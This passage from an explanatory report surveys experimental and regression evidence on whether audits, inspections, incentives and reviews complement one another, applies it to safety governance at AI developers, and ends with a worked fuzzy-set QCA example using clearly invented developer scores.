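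With a standard error that size, the researchers could reliably have detected only an interaction of about 10 points or more, nearly three times the inspections' own effect of 3.7 points. Detecting an interaction of 3.7 points would have required roughly seven times as many plants, but the audit study already included every eligible plant in the two regions.

The answer might also differ with another measure of success. With neither change, about 2.5% of readings were more than ten times the limit. The audit reform reduced this share to about 0.8%, while inspections had no visible effect on it. Inspections seem to have moved some plants from just above the limit to just below it, whereas honest audits affected the worst polluters. Each of these effects is significant only at the 10% level, so the contrast is suggestive at best. If the contrast is real, the two practices mostly affected different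 plants, and counting readings within the limit would understate what the audits achieved.

The experiment also excluded the most likely way for audits and inspections to reinforce each other, so the results in the table may not hold for audits and inspections in general. Better audits could make inspections more productive by showing the regulator where to send its inspectors, but the researchers had to assign the extra visits at random. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections the regulator chose for itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about plants. A developer that used audit findings to decide which models to monitor most closely might therefore get a quite different result from the one in Gujarat.

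### Rewards, resources and authority

The clearest evidence of complementarity from a factorial experiment comes from schools. Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues (2019), in *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education*, divided 350 Tanzanian primary schools into four groups. In the first group, schools received a grant to spend as they wished. In the second, teachers earned a bonus for each pupil who passed a basic test. The third group had both, and the fourth had neither. After two years, grants alone had not improved test scores, and there was only some evidence that bonuses alone had improved them. Scores rose significantly in schools with both, and by significantly more than the sum of the two separate effects.

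In the four-group comparison, the grants helped where teachers also had a reason to use them well. An evaluation of the grants alone would have missed this and concluded that money does not help. At an AI developer, the likely parallel to the grants is a safety team's budget. Extra staff or computing time for testing may achieve little if nobody gains by finding a problem, and rewarding people for finding problems may achieve little if testers lack the time to look. The Tanzanian result is good evidence that incentives can complement resources, but weaker evidence about whether they complement oversight, because a grant is not a check on anyone.

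*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) examined a setting closer to oversight. About 600 officials in Punjab, Pakistan, bought routine supplies for government offices and needed approval from government accountants. The researchers gave some officials more authority over purchases, some a bonus for good performance, some both and some neither. Officials given only more authority paid 9% less, with no loss of quality. Bonuses had little effect on average.

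The effects of extra authority and bonuses varied with the accountants who approved purchases. Some accountants tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Extra authority helped most under these accountants, while bonuses hardly worked. Bonuses did lower prices where the accountants were prompt. This resembles a chain of steps that must all succeed. An official who looks for a lower price gains nothing if the purchase then waits for months, so a bonus does little until someone fixes the delay. However, the experimenters did not assign prompt and slow accountants at random, and offices with slow ones may have differed in other ways.

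The finding that less control improved results is also easy to misapply. Overpaying for paper wastes a little public money and can be corrected at the next purchase, whereas a release committee makes decisions that are much harder to reverse. The lesson that does transfer is that a slow or obstructive reviewer can cancel the effect of a reward for the people under review. A company whose safety bonus failed for this reason might blame the bonus instead of the reviewer.

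Rewards and penalties can also become less effective after an experiment begins. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an Indian scheme in which a non-profit organisation recorded whether nurses came to work and the local government penalised the worst absentees. Attendance improved sharply at first. Then local health administrators let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", and within eighteen months the scheme had no effect, even though absences were still being recorded. A short trial would have shown that monitoring and penalties were effective together, but not that the managers who applied the penalties had little wish to keep doing so.

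### Does control reduce effort?

A separate line of laboratory research examines the idea that control can weaken motivation. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld gave one player, the agent, 120 points. Each point the agent passed to another player, the principal, was worth two points to the principal, so giving, like effort at work, was a sacrifice for the agent but productive. Before the agent chose how much to pass, the principal could leave the decision free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment.

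Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. In the version with a minimum of 10, they gave an average of about 23 points when trusted and 17.5 when controlled. Many of those who gave less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Control would always help the principal if agents were purely selfish, because they would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled. In the experiment, control raised contributions from agents who would have given almost nothing but lowered those from more generous agents. Whether monitoring helps an employer therefore depends on how many employees are already committed, as the theory of intrinsic motivation would suggest.

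The effect was less damaging in replications. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with a total of 476 participants. They too found that control provoked some people to give less, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. Someone who read only the original paper would probably overestimate the danger of monitoring staff.

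The effect of control also depends on how it is imposed. When Falk and Kosfeld set the same minimum themselves, so that it revealed nothing about the principal's opinion, agents gave more than they did under a minimum the principal had chosen. Schnedler and Vadovic (2011), in *Legitimacy of Control*, found that the hidden cost disappeared when the control did not single out one agent or when it protected the agent's own property. These results support the earlier advice to prefer general rules over targeted ones. But they come from brief, anonymous games with small stakes, where agents decided only how generous to be. An engineer who resents an access log still has career reasons to do good work, and may understand why the company keeps the log.

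### Do several inspectors look less carefully?

In the game of free-riding reviewers, each reviewer looks less often when others are also looking. Experimenters have tested this with real inspection tasks and found milder effects than in the model's worst cases.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean Back or Lean In?*, asked people to search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the rest received boards that a robot had apparently already inspected, with its findings marked. The robot was reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent time on the search, covered almost all of each board, and rated their effort as high. People working after the robot seem to have paid less attention, which a manager would not notice by checking that reviewers had opened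 every file.

The human check was still worthwhile. Suppose the robot catches 90% of defects. If the person checking after it were as attentive as someone working alone and caught 84% of what it missed, 1.6% of defects would escape. At the lower rate of 66%, 3.4% would escape, about twice as many but far below the 10% that would escape the robot alone. Developers who have an AI model screen transcripts before a person reads them should expect a similar effect, and they could measure it by leaving some known problems unmarked and counting how many the person catches.

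*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass and colleagues, 2018) tested double-checking with 43 pairs of nurses, who treated a simulated patient after the researchers had planted two mistakes. With a single check, 54% noticed the wrong vial, and with a double check all of them did. For a wrong dose, the figures were 9% and 33%. Two independent checks at the single-check rates would have caught about 79% and 17%, so the results show no sign that the nurses relied on each other. With so few pairs, the estimates are very uncertain, and the result for the dose could be due to chance. The nurses also worked side by side on one patient and knew someone was watching, which left little room for shirking.

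In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) randomised oversight of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the probability of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects had little effect on average, and reduced losses only where free-riding was limited. Villagers were more likely to act over unpaid wages, which they lost personally, than over missing materials, which cost everyone a little. So whether villagers had a personal reason to check a project mattered more than how many were entitled to check it.

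### From these experiments to AI developers

In Gujarat the outcome was easy to observe. The researchers collected 2,953 pollution samples from 408 plants in the audit study, and an engineer with the right instrument could establish within days whether an auditor had told the truth. No instrument can measure an AI model's risk directly. An outside team can repeat a developer's tests to see whether the reported scores are right, which would be a close equivalent of a back-check, but it cannot use this method to check a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

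Severe harms are also too rare to serve as the outcome in an experiment. Suppose a company with neither audits nor incentives has a 2% chance of a severe incident each year, either practice alone halves it to 1%, and both together reduce it to 0.5%. A four-group experiment would need more than 55,000 company-years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting that interaction, which would take six companies more than 9,000 years. An experimenter therefore must count something more common, such as flaws missed in review or warnings that nobody passed on, and then argue that these predict severe harms.

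As of October 2026, no AI developer appears to have published an experiment in which it randomised its own reviews, audits or staff incentives, although a company could have run one privately. A practical trial would randomise tasks within one company. The developer could plant known flaws in a few hundred small review tasks, add a second check to a random half of them, and offer reviewers a reward for each flaw they find in an independently chosen random half. The auditors reported differently under two systems in the same year, which suggests that people adjust to the terms of each task. However, reviewers might carry habits from one kind of task to another, which would blur the difference between the groups.

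Such a trial would show how checks and rewards interact in ordinary review work. The stakes in a few hundred practice tasks would be too low to establish what happens when an executive wants to ship a valuable model and a reviewer objects. Gujarat's plants, by contrast, had real money at risk, and the regulator had already shut off the power at some of them.

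## Regression studies of firms that combine practices

Companies rarely let researchers randomly assign how staff are paid or supervised, so most evidence on whole organisations comes from companies that chose their own practices. Researchers analyse such data with regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with another among firms that are similar on the other factors measured. They have two standard tests for complementarity, one based on which practices firms adopt together and the other on how well those firms perform.

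### The adoption test and the performance test

The adoption test asks whether firms with one practice are more likely to have another than similar firms without it. The reasoning can be seen in the payoff used earlier for a manager who misjudges interactions, V = A + B + αAB − A² − B². A manager who takes B as given does best by setting

A = (1 + αB)/2

The best level of A rises with B if α is positive, falls if α is negative, and does not depend on B if α is zero. The researcher therefore regresses A on B, holds constant whatever else affects A, and infers the sign of α from the slope.

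For the performance test, the researcher estimates

y = β₀ + β₁a + β₂b + β₁₂ab + controls

where y is the outcome, and a and b are 1 if the firm has the practice and 0 if it does not. Without controls, β₁₂ is the interaction formula applied to the average results of the four groups of firms.

The adoption test works only if managers choose well, because practices that reinforce each other will not tend to appear together if managers pick them at random. But if few managers choose badly, few firms will have one practice without the other, and the performance test will not work. Masschelein and Moers (2020), in *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices*, measured this trade-off with simulated firms. Each firm tried several random combinations of two practices and kept the one with the best result. The table shows how often each test detected a real complementarity between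 practices that firms either had or lacked.

| Combinations each firm tried | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption test | 27% | 71% | 95% | 99% |
| Performance test | 54% | 43% | 23% | 10% |

When there was no interaction, both tests gave false positives about 5% of the time, as they should. When practices varied in degree, the adoption test's rate stayed at about 5%, but the performance test's rate was about 15% even in its most complete form. In the form most common in accounting research, the rate ranged from 16% to 48%.

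Regressions can wrongly suggest that two practices reinforce each other when researchers control for a firm's circumstances too simply, as they often do. Suppose that audits help most at companies with hazardous products, and that these companies also tend to offer safety bonuses. Audits will then seem to work better alongside bonuses, even if bonuses do nothing for them. To avoid this error, researchers need to include a measure of hazard in the regression and also let the effect of audits vary with it. Few of the studies that Masschelein and Moers examined did anything like this.

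Masschelein and Moers recommend the adoption test for most data on real firms. Applying it to safety raises a further difficulty because their simulated managers pursue the outcome the researcher cares about. If an AI developer bears only a small part of the harm its models might cause, its choices show which practices work well together for its own purposes. Two practices could therefore reinforce each other in preventing harm to the public and still seldom be adopted together.

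### A well-run firm that adopts everything

Both tests can also fail because managers know things about their firms that researchers do not. In *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, Athey and Stern (1998) modelled firms whose gains from each practice differ in ways the researcher cannot observe.

Suppose audits and incentives do not interact at any of 100 firms. At 80 ordinary firms, an audit prevents 10 incidents and incentives prevent 15, and the firms adopt them more or less at random. The other 20 firms are well run. Their staff act on what auditors find and their managers set sensible targets, so each practice prevents 10 more incidents than at an ordinary firm, and all 20 therefore adopt both.

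| | Neither | Audit alone | Incentives alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firms | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Incidents each prevents | 0 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Well-run firms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Incidents each prevents | – | – | – | 45 |
| Average that the researcher sees | 0 | 10 | 15 | 35 |

A researcher who cannot tell the two kinds of firm apart will calculate an interaction of 35 − 10 − 15 + 0 = +10, when the true figure is zero. The adoption test gives the same wrong answer. Of the 60 firms with audits, 67% also have incentives, compared with 50% of the 40 firms without audits. The same hidden factor causes both errors, so a researcher who ran both tests might wrongly take their agreement as confirmation.

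Hidden differences can also conceal a real complementarity. Suppose the interaction is +10, so ordinary firms with both practices prevent 35 incidents. Instead of the well-run firms, there are 10 firms where audits work unusually well and 10 where incentives do. Each adopts only the practice that works unusually well for it, and prevents 15 more incidents than an ordinary firm would with that practice alone. Firms now prevent an average of 15 incidents with audits alone, 20 with incentives alone and 35 with both, so the estimated interaction is zero. The adoption test even suggests that the practices are substitutes, since 40% of firms with audits have incentives, compared with 60% of firms without audits.

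In Athey and Stern's model, the direction of the error depends on whether the practices really are complements and on whether firms that gain unusually much from one also gain unusually much from the other. They propose estimating adoption and results together, using outside factors that affect whether firms adopt a practice but are unrelated to the unobserved part of its benefit. Klein (2007), in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*, notes that these factors must be specific to each practice. For instance, a state might subsidise audits for reasons unrelated to how useful local firms would find them, but incentives would need a separate factor. The White House accord would be little use here because it introduces several practices at once.

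### Steel finishing lines

Another way to limit hidden differences is to study nearly identical workplaces. *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1997) studied 36 production lines, owned by 17 companies, that finish steel in the same way. A line unrolls a coil of steel, treats the sheet and rolls it up again, and workers weld each coil to the next so the line can run without stopping. Productivity depends heavily on uptime, the share of scheduled time that the line is running.

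Ichniowski and Shaw (1995) describe the data in detail in *Old Dogs and New Tricks*. They and their colleague visited the plants, interviewed managers, workers and union representatives, and collected 2,190 monthly observations. The lines fell into four groups according to how many newer employment practices they used, such as incentive pay, careful hiring, problem-solving teams, job rotation, training and job security.

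| Practices in place | Share of lines, January 1992 | Estimated uptime | Gain over lines with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | About 88% | – |
| Communication with workers, teams with low participation | 42% | 90.5% | 2.4 points |
| Many, usually including training and active teams | 31% | 91.6% | 3.6 points |
| All | 11% | 94.2% | 6.2 points |

Ichniowski and Shaw used cost data from one line to estimate that moving from none of the newer practices to all of them would be worth about $173,000 a month. Separate effects that merely added up could produce the same gain, so this estimate does not show that the practices are complements. More relevantly, Ichniowski and colleagues report in the 1995 working paper that adopting individual practices in isolation had no effect on productivity. If each practice has no effect alone and the whole set has a large effect, at least some of the practices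 must reinforce one another.

The evidence on practices used alone is probably limited, though. In January 1992 no line had exactly one of the main practices, since even the lines that had reformed least combined teams with some form of communication. This clustering is a finding of the adoption test. For example, incentive pay and careful hiring had a correlation of 0.46. But the age of the lines could explain some of the clustering, because the newest lines were much more likely to have the whole set.

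Ichniowski and Shaw also compared each line before and after it changed its practices, which removes the effect of anything permanent about a line, such as its location. Uptime rose by 2.5 points when lines moved from no newer practices to the second group in the table, and by 3.5 points when they moved to the third. These gains almost exactly match those from the comparison between lines. No line moved to the full set during the study, so the largest gain, 6.2 points, comes entirely from comparing different lines. Only four lines had the full set in January 1992, and they may have belonged to well-run firms like those in the earlier example.

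The before-and-after comparison also has a weakness, because older lines tended to reform when they faced closure, often under new managers who believed in the newer practices. Ichniowski and Shaw write that their visits revealed no other change that could explain the improvement, but fear of closure or better managers might have raised uptime whatever practices the lines adopted.

*Opportunity Counts*, a later study by Boning, Ichniowski and Shaw of 34 lines at smaller steel mills, found that group incentive pay raised productivity on average and that adding problem-solving teams raised it further. Together the two practices yielded more than 3,000 extra tons of steel a year, worth over $1.4 million. Teams helped most on complex lines, where workers presumably had more problems to solve. Correcting for how plants choose their practices changed the estimates little. If the same holds for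 AI developers who reward people for finding flaws, also giving those people time to investigate will help most when the system is complicated.

### Performance pay, analytics and software

Performance pay and measurement are closer to the incentives and monitoring of economic theory. In *Three-Way Complementarities* (2012), Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu studied three practices at 189 firms: performance pay, analytics that track employee performance, and software for managing staff. They combined 11 years of data on software adoption with a survey of pay and analytics.

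The study found that firms that already had performance pay and analytics were the most likely to adopt the software. Adoption was associated with a large productivity premium at firms that had all three practices, but with less benefit when the software was used alone. The three practices together also achieved disproportionately more than any two, so a study that examined only two at a time would have missed part of the effect.

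Aral and colleagues also checked whether successful firms simply buy more software. Some firms bought the system years before they began using it. Productivity rose when they began using it rather than when they bought it, which is hard to explain if prosperity caused the purchase. The check is less informative about the other two practices, pay and analytics. According to course notes from Temple University, about 90 of the firms adopted the software and the survey of their personnel practices dates from 2005, so the researchers could not date changes in those practices as precisely.

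These results support Milgrom and Roberts's claim that better measurement makes performance pay more worthwhile, but the outcome measured is productivity. A developer that combined the three practices to reward rapid releases might get more releases and less care, as the model of an employee with two tasks predicts. The study supports combining safety measurement with safety rewards only to the extent that the developer can measure safety as well as these firms measured output.

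### Single pairs and whole systems

Ennen and Richter reviewed 73 empirical studies from 1988 to 2008 and found that the results depended heavily on the method. Of the 44 studies that tested interactions between particular elements, 19 found only complementarity, 5 found none, and 20 had mixed results. Of the 29 studies that compared whole systems, 23 or 24 (the paper gives both figures) found only complementarity. Results differed by method even among studies of similar employment practices. Three studies of individual pairs tested between four and ten relationships each, and each found only one pair of complements.

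Ennen and Richter conclude that complementarities tend to emerge only in complete systems. They may be right, and the steel and software studies fit their conclusion, but studies of whole systems may also use an easier test. In the first section's example of substitutes, a researcher would find that companies with both practices prevented 20 more incidents than companies with neither, and might report that the system was successful, even though each practice made the other less useful.

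The review also found that resources such as technical knowledge more often reinforced something of a different kind, such as a strategy or a way of organising work, than other resources. One study found that research skills and expertise in patent law were substitutes. This is consistent with the arithmetic of checks, which implies that a developer with a strong review committee should expect more from protecting whistleblowers than from adding a second, similar committee.

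Nearly all the studies were cross-sectional, comparing firms at a single point in time, and most measured success by the firm's own performance. Ennen and Richter found no experiments and only one study of organisations other than companies.

### Boards, shareholders and executive pay

Research on corporate governance is closer to the oversight of AI developers, because it studies how shareholders and boards control executives. Two influential studies from the 1990s found signs that one form of control can substitute for another. *Managerial Incentives, Monitoring, and Risk Bearing* (Beatty and Zajac, 1994) studied companies that had recently gone public. Riskier companies relied less on incentive pay, and companies with weaker incentives tended to have boards better suited to monitoring. *Boards of Directors and Substitution Effects of Alternative Governance Mechanisms* (Rediker and Seth,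 1995) found that American bank holding companies had less monitoring by outside directors when other mechanisms, including large outside shareholders and share ownership by managers, were stronger.

Both studies mainly show which mechanisms companies use together, so they resemble the adoption test with a negative result. Such a result does not prove that one mechanism can do the other's job, because it has other possible explanations. In the linear contract, a risky company offers weaker rewards. The same risk may make the company harder to understand, which would give shareholders a reason to want an active board. Risk could therefore produce the negative correlation even if active boards made incentive pay more effective. Beatty and Zajac measured risk, but no researcher can measure everything that affects how useful a board or a bonus is.

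Masschelein and Moers describe a similar case. If uncertainty leads firms to delegate more decisions to managers and rely less on accounting bonuses, delegation and bonuses can be negatively correlated even when they are complements. Researchers can remove that bias by controlling for uncertainty, if they measure it well.

A company's mix of practices also depends on who chooses it. An influential chief executive might secure both a large shareholding and a board that does not ask difficult questions. The company would then have strong incentives and weak monitoring, which looks like substitution but does not show that the incentives adequately replace the monitoring. To test replacement, a researcher needs to compare how weakening one mechanism changes the outcome when the other is in place and when it is absent.

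### Social responsibility and acquisitions

Some later studies also look at outcomes. *Complementary or Substitutive Effects?* (Oh, Kim and Chang, 2018) followed American firms from 2004 to 2010 and examined how combinations of governance mechanisms affected corporate social responsibility. The mechanisms mainly acted as substitutes, so firms could reach similar levels of responsibility with different combinations. Social responsibility resembles safety more than productivity does, because much of the benefit goes to people outside the firm. But if the measure has a maximum score, firms that already do well have little room to improve, and this alone can make any two mechanisms look like substitutes.

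*Connecting the Dots* (Hussain, García-Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) found a more varied pattern in 7,739 yearly observations of American firms from 2006 to 2015. The study treated the financial analysts who follow a company as outside monitors. Analysts complemented boards that had more independent directors, more women or a committee for social responsibility, but substituted for weaker boards, such as very large ones or those chaired by the chief executive.

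In these results, whether outside scrutiny reinforces good governance depends on the practice it is combined with. Analysts complement independent directors but substitute for a separate board chair, since they add most where the chief executive chairs the board. An outside auditor of an AI developer might likewise be more useful when a board committee is ready to act on its findings, and less useful when another body already prevents the chief executive from controlling the board's agenda.

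Panayi, Bozos and Veronesi (2021), in *Corporate governance “bundles” and firm acquisitiveness*, studied 1,171 acquisitions by 799 American firms between 1998 and 2015. They examined monitoring by the board and by institutional investors, the chief executive's pay incentives, and the threat of takeover. Some of these mechanisms acted as complements and others as substitutes in their effect on how readily firms bought other companies.

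Here, knowing that two mechanisms are complements reveals little about whether combining them is desirable. Executives may buy companies to build an empire at shareholders' expense, but an acquisition can also be a good investment. Two mechanisms that together increase acquisitions might therefore encourage either waste or sound investment. The same problem would arise in a study of how often AI developers delay a release, since a delay may result from a careful review or a badly organised one.

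The sign of an interaction between two mechanisms can also depend on a third. Panayi and colleagues cite a study by Florackis and others in which ownership and dividends acted as substitutes in limiting the misuse of spare cash, but only where lenders monitored the firm closely. A regression can include such three-way interactions, but each one divides the firms into smaller groups. Four yes/no practices can be combined in sixteen ways, so 160 firms spread evenly would give only 10 firms per combination. Real firms cluster in a few combinations, leaving fewer in the rest. This is one reason some governance researchers have turned to set-theoretic methods, as in a study of S&P 1500 firms described in a later section.

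### Self-policing under outside surveillance

The closest parallel to a developer's voluntary safety commitments comes from environmental regulation. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police their own compliance, and the study examined when such commitments led to real improvement.

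Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. This suggests that outside surveillance and self-policing are complements. Facilities that expect inspectors have more reason to find their own violations first, and those with working internal checks can respond better to what inspectors find. Surveillance of competitors may help because it reduces the advantage a rival could gain by neglecting the rules.

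By contrast, facilities that made a commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely to keep it than those that made one without such a threat. The threat may have weakened a sincere wish to comply, as in the theory of intrinsic motivation. It may also have drawn in facilities that wanted only to avoid punishment. These explanations are hard to separate because the facilities in Short and Toffel's data chose whether to make a commitment. Regulators also choose whom to inspect, so part of the benefit of surveillance could reflect the kinds of facility they inspected.

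Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through on self-policing. Self-policing therefore worked least well at the facilities that most needed to improve, and Short and Toffel concluded that it could not replace conventional enforcement. The facilities that did improve had a regulator with legal powers to inspect them and penalise violations. The White House accord has no such regulator behind it, so the internal controls of developers that join it may get much less outside support.

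## How fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis works

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) examines whole combinations of practices, whereas a regression with interactions splits the organisations into smaller groups with each practice added. QCA looks for combinations that are sufficient for an outcome, meaning that organisations with the combination consistently have the outcome. More than one combination may be sufficient. Fuzzy-set QCA (fsQCA) handles practices and outcomes that vary by degree.

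Charles Ragin introduced QCA in 1987, largely for researchers comparing countries, who often had too few cases for regression but too many to compare systematically by hand. Misangyi, Greckhamer and colleagues (2017) say in *Embracing Causal Complexity* that it suits outcomes that depend on several conditions together and that organisations can reach by more than one route. It also allows a practice to help in one combination and do nothing, or even harm, in another. Baumgartner and Falk describe causes that may have no effect until all their parts are present, and outcomes that can still occur when one route is blocked. The arithmetic of release decisions included both patterns, because some steps must all succeed and some checks can replace each other.

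Regression usually estimates average effects, whereas QCA is used to check whether organisations with a certain combination of practices belong to the set with the outcome. An audit might therefore have a small average effect and still be an essential part of one successful combination. Thiem argues in *Still Lost in Translation* that it is a mistake to think the two methods share the same logic of inference.

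### Choosing cases and conditions

The researcher first defines the outcome, then picks cases that can help explain it. These should include both successes and failures, especially failures by organisations that might have been expected to succeed. Greckhamer, Furnari and colleagues (2018) warn in *Studying configurations with qualitative comparative analysis* against relying on a random sample, because it may miss a rare but important combination.

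The researcher also needs a reason to expect the chosen conditions to work in combination. The number of conditions has to be small, because k conditions make 2ᵏ possible combinations. Three conditions make 8 combinations, four make 16 and ten make 1,024. Greckhamer and colleagues regard 12 to 50 cases as a small sample, so even five conditions, with 32 combinations, can leave many combinations without a case.

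One remedy is to merge related conditions, for example by combining a release committee and an internal audit unit into a single condition called "internal checking". However, the analysis could then no longer show whether the two reinforce or replace each other.

### Calibration with three anchors

Calibration turns each raw measure into a degree of membership in a set, from 0 to 1. The set needs a definition that a case can meet or fail to meet. Ragin (2024) explains in *QCA Research Notes* that "income" is a variable but "high income" is a set. Similarly, "incentives" has to become a set such as "strong incentives for caution".

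In the usual method, the researcher chooses three values of the raw measure as anchors. One marks full membership and gets a score of 0.95, one marks full non-membership and gets 0.05, and the crossover point between them gets 0.5. A case above the crossover is more in the set than out of it. An S-shaped curve supplies the other scores:

membership = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here z is 0 at the crossover, 3 at the upper anchor and −3 at the lower one. It changes linearly between neighbouring anchors and continues at the same rate beyond the outer two.

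Suppose a researcher measures incentives by the share of executives' bonuses that depends on safety results, and sets the anchors at 5%, 20% and 40%. A developer with a share of 35% is three-quarters of the way from the crossover to the upper anchor, so z is 2.25 and its score is 0.90. A developer with a share of 10% has a z of −2 and a score of 0.12. Moving from 20% to 40% raises the score by 0.45, but moving from 40% to 60% raises it by less than 0.05, because setting the upper anchor at 40% treats differences above it as mostly unimportant.

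The anchors should come from knowledge outside the sample where possible. In a study of poverty in the United States, Ragin scored a household 0.05 for avoiding poverty if its income equalled the official poverty line, 0.5 if its income was twice the line and 0.95 if three times. For a family of four in 1989, three times the line was about $37,500, slightly above the median family income of the following year. Greckhamer and colleagues accept sample-based anchors only as a last resort. If the crossover were always the sample's median, half of all developers would count as having strong incentives even if none of them did.

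A case's score for not being in a set is 1 minus its score for being in it. A developer that scores 0.2 for strong incentives therefore scores 0.8 for "not strong" incentives. Labeling this second set "weak incentives" can be misleading, because it also includes moderate incentives.

### From scores to a truth table

The eight developers in the following example are invented. The table gives their scores for strong internal review (R), strong external audit (A), strong incentives for caution (I) and a good safety outcome (Y).

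| Invented developer | R | A | I | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A truth table has one row for each possible combination, so this one has eight. A developer's membership in a row is the lowest of its scores for the parts of that row. For example, developer 2 scores 0.8 for review, 0.8 for not having a strong audit and 0.9 for incentives, so its membership in "review and incentives without audit" is 0.8. Its membership in every other row is 0.2 or less.

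Every case belongs to every row to some degree, but has membership above 0.5 in only one. The researcher counts the case as an example of that row. An online chapter called *The truth table* explains that this works only if no score is exactly 0.5. A developer with a score of 0.5 for audit would belong equally to a row with an audit and a row without one.

The researcher then sets a frequency threshold, which is the minimum number of examples a row needs to be analysed. The threshold is usually one in small samples. It can be higher in large samples, but Greckhamer and colleagues advise keeping at least 80% of the cases. In the invented data, each row has exactly one example.

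### Consistency

If a combination is sufficient for a good outcome, the organisations with that combination should be a subset of those with the outcome. In fuzzy sets this means that no case should score higher for the combination than for the outcome. Consistency measures how close the data come to this. If X is a case's membership in the combination and Y its membership in the outcome, and Σ means adding up over all cases, then

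consistency = Σmin(X, Y) / ΣX

For the row with audit and incentives but no strong review, the eight memberships are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 1.8. Only developer 8's membership is higher than its outcome score, by 0.1, so the sum of the minimums is 1.7 and the consistency is 1.7/1.8, or 0.94.

| Review | Audit | Incentives | Example | Consistency | PRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
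| Yes | Yes | Yes | Developer 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Developer 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Developer 3 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| No | No | Yes | Developer 7 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | Developer 5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Developer 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | Developer 6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| No | No | No | Developer 8 | 0.60 | 0 |

Researchers commonly require a consistency of at least 0.80, which the top three rows meet. Some also look for a large gap in consistency between consecutive rows. In Ragin's poverty study, consistency dropped from 0.745 in the sixth row to 0.587 in the seventh, so he suggested 0.745 as a plausible threshold. When there is no obvious gap, he recommends lowering the threshold one row at a time and reporting how the result changes.

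### Cases that fit both the outcome and its absence

Developer 7 has strong incentives but neither check, and its outcome score of 0.4 makes it more a failure than a success. Yet its row has a consistency of 0.76, not far below the threshold. The other seven developers have only small memberships in this row, but these add up to 1.0. Almost all of that total counts as consistent, because even a poor outcome score is usually higher than a membership of 0.1 or 0.2.

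The same small memberships also fit the absence of a good outcome. The row's consistency with that absence is 0.94, so the two figures add up to 1.70. With yes/no data they would add up to 1. In a more extreme example from Ragin, none of the eight cases scores above 0.4 for the condition, yet by the consistency formula the condition is perfectly sufficient for both the outcome and its absence.

The proportional reduction in inconsistency, or PRI, corrects for this by removing the part that fits both:

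PRI = [Σmin(X, Y) − Σmin(X, Y, 1 − Y)] / [ΣX − Σmin(X, Y, 1 − Y)]

Developer 7's row has a total membership of 1.7, of which 1.3 is consistent with the outcome. The part consistent with both the outcome and its absence is also 1.3, so the PRI is (1.3 − 1.3)/(1.7 − 1.3), or zero. For developer 3's row, it is (1.7 − 1.3)/(1.8 − 1.3), or 0.8. Greckhamer and colleagues treat a PRI below 0.5 as a sign of significant inconsistency. Ragin advises researchers to follow PRI when it differs much from ordinary consistency, perhaps with a lower threshold such as 0.7.

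If the researcher in this example had used only ordinary consistency with a threshold of 0.75, developer 7's row would have passed. All four rows with incentives, and no others, would then have passed, and the study would have concluded that incentives are enough without any check. The PRI of zero for developer 7's row is a reason to reject that conclusion.

### Minimisation

The researcher next simplifies the rows that passed. If two of them differ in only one condition, that condition makes no difference when the others are as they are, so it can be dropped. The rows for developers 1 and 2 both have review and incentives and differ only in audit, so they reduce to "review and incentives". The rows for developers 1 and 3 reduce in the same way to "audit and incentives". A row can be used more than once. The result is

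I and (R or A)

In larger tables, these comparisons can produce more short combinations than are needed to account for all the rows that passed. The researcher then keeps the smallest set of combinations that accounts for all those rows. Sometimes several sets are equally small, and the data give no basis for choosing among them.

A developer's score for the whole result is calculated by taking the higher of two scores for "or" and the lower for "and". Developer 3's higher score for the two checks is 0.9 and its score for incentives is 0.8, so its score for the whole result is 0.8. The eight scores add up to 3.5, of which 3.3 is consistent with the outcome, so the consistency is 3.3 divided by 3.5, or 0.94.

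Coverage is the share of the outcome that a combination accounts for:

coverage = Σmin(X, Y) / ΣY

The outcome scores add up to 3.7, so the coverage of the whole result is 3.3/3.7, or 0.89. Researchers also calculate coverage for each part of the result. Raw coverage includes cases that other parts account for too, and unique coverage leaves them out.

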